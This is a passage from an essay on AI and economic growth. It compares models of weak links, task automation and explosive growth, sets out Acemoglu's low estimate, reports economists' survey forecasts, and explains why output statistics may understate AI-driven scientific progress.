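| 0.3 | −2.33 | 1.34 | 1.35 | 1.35 |
| 0.5 | −1 | 1.8 | 1.98 | 2 |
| 1 | 0 (as a limit) | 3.2 | 10 | No ceiling |
| 2 | 0.5 | 4.3 | 30 | No ceiling |

When *p* is −1, the formula becomes *Y* = 1/(0.5/*K* + 0.5/*L*). Unlimited machine work removes the first term and leaves 1/0.5 = 2, the same limit that Amdahl's law gives for a project that is half thinking.

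The table shows levels of output, and growth depends on how quickly the economy moves between them. Doubling output adds about 7% a year to growth if it takes ten years, but only 1.4% if it takes 50. The boost also fades over time. If machine work grows 50% every year and the elasticity is one half, output grows 20% in the first year, about 3% in the seventh and 0.4% in the twelfth. By then machine work is so abundant that its price has collapsed, and its share of total income has fallen from half to about 1%.

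Economists call this pattern Baumol's cost disease, after William Baumol, who noticed that industries that improve quickly, such as agriculture, often shrink as a share of the economy. *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (Aghion, Jones and Jones, 2017) applied the idea to AI and argued that growth may depend on what is "essential and yet hard to improve". The Gradient's *Why transformative artificial intelligence is really, really hard to achieve* cites historical evidence from Acemoglu, Autor and Patterson that uneven innovation across industries has slowed American productivity growth.

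Computers seem to fit the pattern too. Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) quotes Charles Jones's observation that a desktop computer now has roughly 100 million times the power of the best machines of the early 1970s. Yet American growth stayed near 2% a year. This is good evidence that an enormous improvement in one input needn't speed up growth, but superintelligence could take over far more kinds of work than those computers could.

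### When people do a shrinking share of the tasks

So far the split of tasks between *K* and *L* has been fixed. Automation changes it, leaving people with a smaller fraction *f* of all tasks. *Explosive growth from AI automation* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) calculates how much output would rise if machines could do unlimited work on the tasks people no longer do.

Output rises because fewer tasks hold the economy back and because the people who used to do the automated tasks can help with the rest. With an elasticity of one half, each effect multiplies output by 1/*f*, so together they multiply it by 1/*f*².

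| Share of tasks left to people | Output if nobody changes tasks | Output if everyone moves to the remaining tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 times | 4 times |
| 10% | 10 times | 100 times |
| 5% | 20 times | 400 times |
| 1% | 100 times | 10,000 times |

With an elasticity of 0.3, leaving people a tenth of the tasks would raise output 27-fold instead of 100-fold. All these figures are too high in practice, because AI work will never be unlimited. Erdil and Besiroglu point out that if AI adds only nine times the present amount of work to each task, even full automation can't raise output more than tenfold. The gain could also arrive slowly. A 100-fold increase would mean growth of 58% a year if it took ten years, but less than 10% a year if it took 50.

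The outcome depends heavily on whether the share of tasks people do reaches zero or only approaches it. In one example from Aghion and colleagues, machines take over a constant fraction of the remaining tasks each year. Growth settles at a steady rate, and workers still earn about two-thirds of all income even though they do almost none of the tasks. If machines take over every task in producing goods, growth keeps accelerating. If they take over every task in research, incomes become infinite in a finite time. These results assume an elasticity below 1. At exactly 1, automating a large enough share of tasks can cause explosive growth.

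So the last few per cent of tasks could matter more than all the others. *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (Jones, 2026) similarly concludes that growth won't accelerate much until machines can do the vast majority of the tasks that limit it.

### How long can weak links slow growth?

Economists call a task that limits everything else a weak link. The standard example is the space shuttle *Challenger*, which broke apart in 1986 after a rubber seal failed. The shuttle's other parts could not make up for that failure, however well they worked.

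Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, use American data to estimate how quickly weak links disappear. They find that since 1950, machines in private business have improved at their tasks at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people have at theirs. They also find that if businesses had stopped automating new tasks in 1950, productivity growth up to 2023 would have been at least 87% lower.

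They then ask what would happen if machines became infinitely productive at one kind of work. Software makes up about 2% of the economy, so with an elasticity of 0.5, infinitely good software would raise output by only about 2%. Thinking work that people could do remotely might make up a third of the economy. Automating all of it would raise output by 18% with an elasticity of 0.3 and by 50% with an elasticity of 0.5, and would more than triple output with an elasticity of 0.75.

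Superintelligence could raise output by more than 18%, because that figure assumes that the people whose work machines take over do nothing else. If they doubled the labour available for the remaining human tasks, the same formula would give a 48% gain, or a doubling of output with an elasticity of one half. Former lawyers probably wouldn't be as good at wiring houses as electricians are, so the true gain would lie in between. The 18% figure also leaves out any new technology that the machines invent.

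Jones and Tonetti's full model includes both effects, because workers can change tasks and machines help with research. They run it with an elasticity of 0.3 and two different rates of machine improvement:

- If machines keep improving at the pace of private business since 1950, growth rises from 2% to only 2.5% by 2075. Incomes in 2060 are 13% higher than they would be without the acceleration.
- If all machines improve as fast as those in the computer industry, growth approaches 10% by 2040. Incomes become infinite before 2060, unless some essential tasks always need people.

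In the first simulation, AI is like earlier automation, so its results have little relevance to superintelligence. The second is more relevant, but even there the economy takes about 40 years to remove its weak links.

Both rely on what Jones and Tonetti call a "heroic measurement". They asked ChatGPT to estimate which tasks businesses had automated in each year. If the true rate of automation was half what ChatGPT estimated, their estimate of machines' advantage in private business would fall from 3.6 points a year to 0.1.

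Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, thinks weak links explain most of the gap between economists' forecasts and those of AI researchers. Bayesian Investor, in *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), expects growth of at least 30% a year by 2040, mainly because he expects machines to take over the remaining tasks sooner than Jones does. This disagreement is as much about AI and robots as about economics, since two people could accept the same formula and elasticity and still have one expect 3% growth and the other 30%.

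### The case for explosive growth

Erdil and Besiroglu define explosive growth as world output rising at least 30% above its previous peak in a single year. They give about even odds that AI will automate most work and cause such growth by 2100. Erdil also doubts that AI can improve itself explosively without more chips or data, but this is compatible with the economic argument, which relies on building more chips and machines.

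He and Besiroglu mainly argue that an economy could invest in making more AI workers, which it can't do with people. Suppose AI can do all human work, and the economy doubles both its machines and its AI workers. That alone doubles output. The doubled research effort also improves technology, though by less than it once would have, because ideas have become harder to find. On Bloom and colleagues' estimates, it would eventually raise the level of technology by about 25%. Doubling inputs therefore raises output 2.5-fold, which leaves more to invest, so the next doubling of inputs comes sooner.

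A second argument does not depend on new technology. Erdil and Besiroglu estimated in 2023 that enough computing hardware to match one human brain would cost about $15,000. If AI running on that hardware could do an average American's job, investing 20% of output would be enough for growth above 30%. If the brain does ten times as much computation as they assumed, explosive growth looks unlikely at 2023 prices, though the price of computing hardware halves about every two and a half years.

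Their calculation leaves out robots, which may cost much more than the computing. They mention that a spot-welding robot costs around $100,000. By their formula, buying one for every four AI workers would raise the necessary investment from 20% of output to about 40%, a rate that only a few fast-growing Asian economies have sustained. Buying one for every AI worker would raise it above 80%. If hardware prices keep halving, the computing for one AI worker will cost a few hundred dollars by 2036, so almost all the expense will be in the robots. Cheap machine cognition wouldn't be enough for this kind of explosion unless it also made robots cheap.

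Investors also can't build chip factories and power stations all at once. *GATE* (2025), a model from Epoch AI, accounts for this with "adjustment costs", which make investment less effective when it grows too quickly. It also links the share of work that AI can do to the computing power behind it. Anyone can change the model's assumptions online, so it's more useful for testing which assumptions matter than for finding a single growth rate.

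### Why Acemoglu's estimate is so small

In *The simple macroeconomics of AI* (2025), the economist Daron Acemoglu estimates that AI will raise total factor productivity by no more than 0.66% over ten years, or less than 0.07 percentage points a year. He multiplies the share of the economy's tasks that AI affects by the average saving on each. According to MIT Sloan, he expects AI to do about 5% of tasks profitably within ten years, which implies an average saving of about 13%. He thinks even 0.66% may be too high, because early studies tested AI on tasks that are easy to learn.

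The estimate is reasonable for the AI in those studies, but not for human-level AI or superintelligence. If AI halved the cost of half of all tasks, the same multiplication would give a 25% gain. Even for today's AI, the estimate depends on which studies are used. Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel applied Acemoglu's method to different studies and got a gain of about 0.7 percentage points a year, ten times his figure.

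*Contra Acemoglu on AI* objects most strongly to Acemoglu's omission of AI's effect on research. It argues that the rate of productivity growth could double even if AI did no more than let more fields use computing power to make discoveries. Acemoglu's method can't capture this effect because it counts savings on existing tasks, not new inventions.

| Estimate | Result | Assumption that matters most |
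|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu | Under 0.07 points a year of extra productivity growth | AI profitably does about 5% of tasks and doesn't speed up research |
| Jones and Tonetti, slower version | 2.5% growth by 2075 | Machines improve at their past pace, with an elasticity of 0.3 |
| Jones and Tonetti, faster version | Nearly 10% growth by 2040 | All machines improve as fast as computers |
| Aghion and colleagues | Anything from steady growth to infinite incomes | Whether machines take over the last essential tasks |
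| Erdil and Besiroglu | At least 30% growth, with about even odds by 2100 | AI and robots can replace nearly all workers cheaply |
| *GATE* | Depends on the user's settings | Growth in computing power, and how quickly investment can expand |

### What do economists expect if AI advances quickly?

*Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) reports growth forecasts from 69 economists, 52 AI experts, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public. The Forecasting Research Institute, working with economists at the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago and several universities, ran the survey between October 2025 and February 2026.

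Respondents also forecast growth under a "rapid" scenario, in which AI surpasses people at most mental and physical tasks by 2030. In this scenario, AI can finish years of research in months or days and robots can help in any home or factory, all as cheaply and reliably as people. The economists gave this scenario a 14% chance on average.

| Group | Annual US growth, 2025–2029 | Same, rapid scenario | Annual US growth, 2045–2049 | Same, rapid scenario |
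|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 2.5% | 3.3% | 2.5% | 3.5% |
| AI experts | 2.5% | 3.7% | 3.0% | 5.3% |
| Superforecasters | 2.5% | 3.7% | 2.5% | 4.0% |
| General public | 2.4% | 3.5% | 2.8% | 4.5% |

Even the AI experts' median forecast is far below explosive growth. The median economist gives only a 10% chance of growth above 7% in the late 2040s under the rapid scenario. But an extra percentage point of growth compounds over time, and on the economists' figures the American economy would be 25% larger in 2050 under rapid progress.

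These forecasts are surprisingly low given what the scenario assumes. If machines could do most mental and physical work as cheaply as people, few weak links would be left. Growth in Jones and Tonetti's faster simulation already exceeds 6% by 2030. A forecast of 3.5% growth two decades after such AI arrives makes sense only if adoption is very slow or limits outside AI persist. The economists mostly gave reasons of this kind, pointing to the decades that electricity and personal computers took to raise productivity, and to ageing populations, trade wars, and shortages of energy and chips.

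Some respondents may not have taken the scenario literally, as probably happened in the AI Impacts surveys. Only about 3% of the experts invited completed the survey, so the sample is also a weak guide to what economists in general think. Karger and colleagues found that disagreement about long-run growth came mostly from different views of how very capable AI would affect the economy, not of how fast AI would improve. So more evidence that AI progress is speeding up might not bring the forecasts much closer together.

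### What the economic data can and can't tell us

From 2021 to 2025, American output grew about 2.4% a year and total factor productivity about 1% a year. In May 2026 commentators still described American growth as average. So AI had not caused an obvious acceleration by then, despite its rapid gains on benchmarks.

That is consistent with nearly every model above. Nobody could detect Acemoglu's 0.07 points a year in data that swing by a point or more from year to year. Explosive growth begins only once AI can replace most workers. In Jones and Tonetti's slower simulation, growth follows almost the same path for 75 years whether or not machines eventually take over every task. Their faster simulation fits less well, because it starts in 2020 with growth of 4.2%.

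Faster growth in output wouldn't necessarily show that AI was making people more productive either. Building a data centre adds to output even if nobody finds a profitable use for it. Total factor productivity is a better measure because it excludes growth that comes from extra investment. The economists in Karger and colleagues' survey expect it to grow 1.2% a year in the late 2020s, or 2% under the rapid scenario. Its growth sped up by about 0.65 percentage points during the computer boom of the late 1990s, so the rapid scenario would bring a noticeably larger increase.

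### Why science could speed up much more than output

Output statistics measure what people produce and buy, so they can leave out much scientific progress. Few discoveries have a market price, and statisticians usually value research by what it costs. OpenAI solved ten open mathematics problems with about $2,000 worth of tokens, so the work would have been valued at roughly $2,000. If mathematicians had spent ten years proving the same theorems, their salaries would have added far more to measured output.

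Medicine has a similar problem. Suppose 100,000 people each spend $20,000 a year managing a disease, and a $1,000 pill then cures them. Spending on the disease falls from $2 billion a year to a one-time total of $100 million. The patients are much better off, but measured output rises only if they and the people who used to treat them go on to produce something else. The statistics also leave out the value of the extra years of healthy life.

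Slow adoption widens the gap between the pace of discovery and the growth of output. Scientists could make discoveries ten times as fast while output grew at close to its old rate for years.

The century of progress in a decade that MacAskill and Moorhouse predict would raise the level of technology about 3.5-fold, or 13% a year. If investment kept pace and businesses adopted every new technology immediately, output would grow by nearly 20% a year, well below the 30% threshold for explosive growth. But an economy that added large numbers of cheap robots and AI workers could pass that threshold for a while without discovering anything new.
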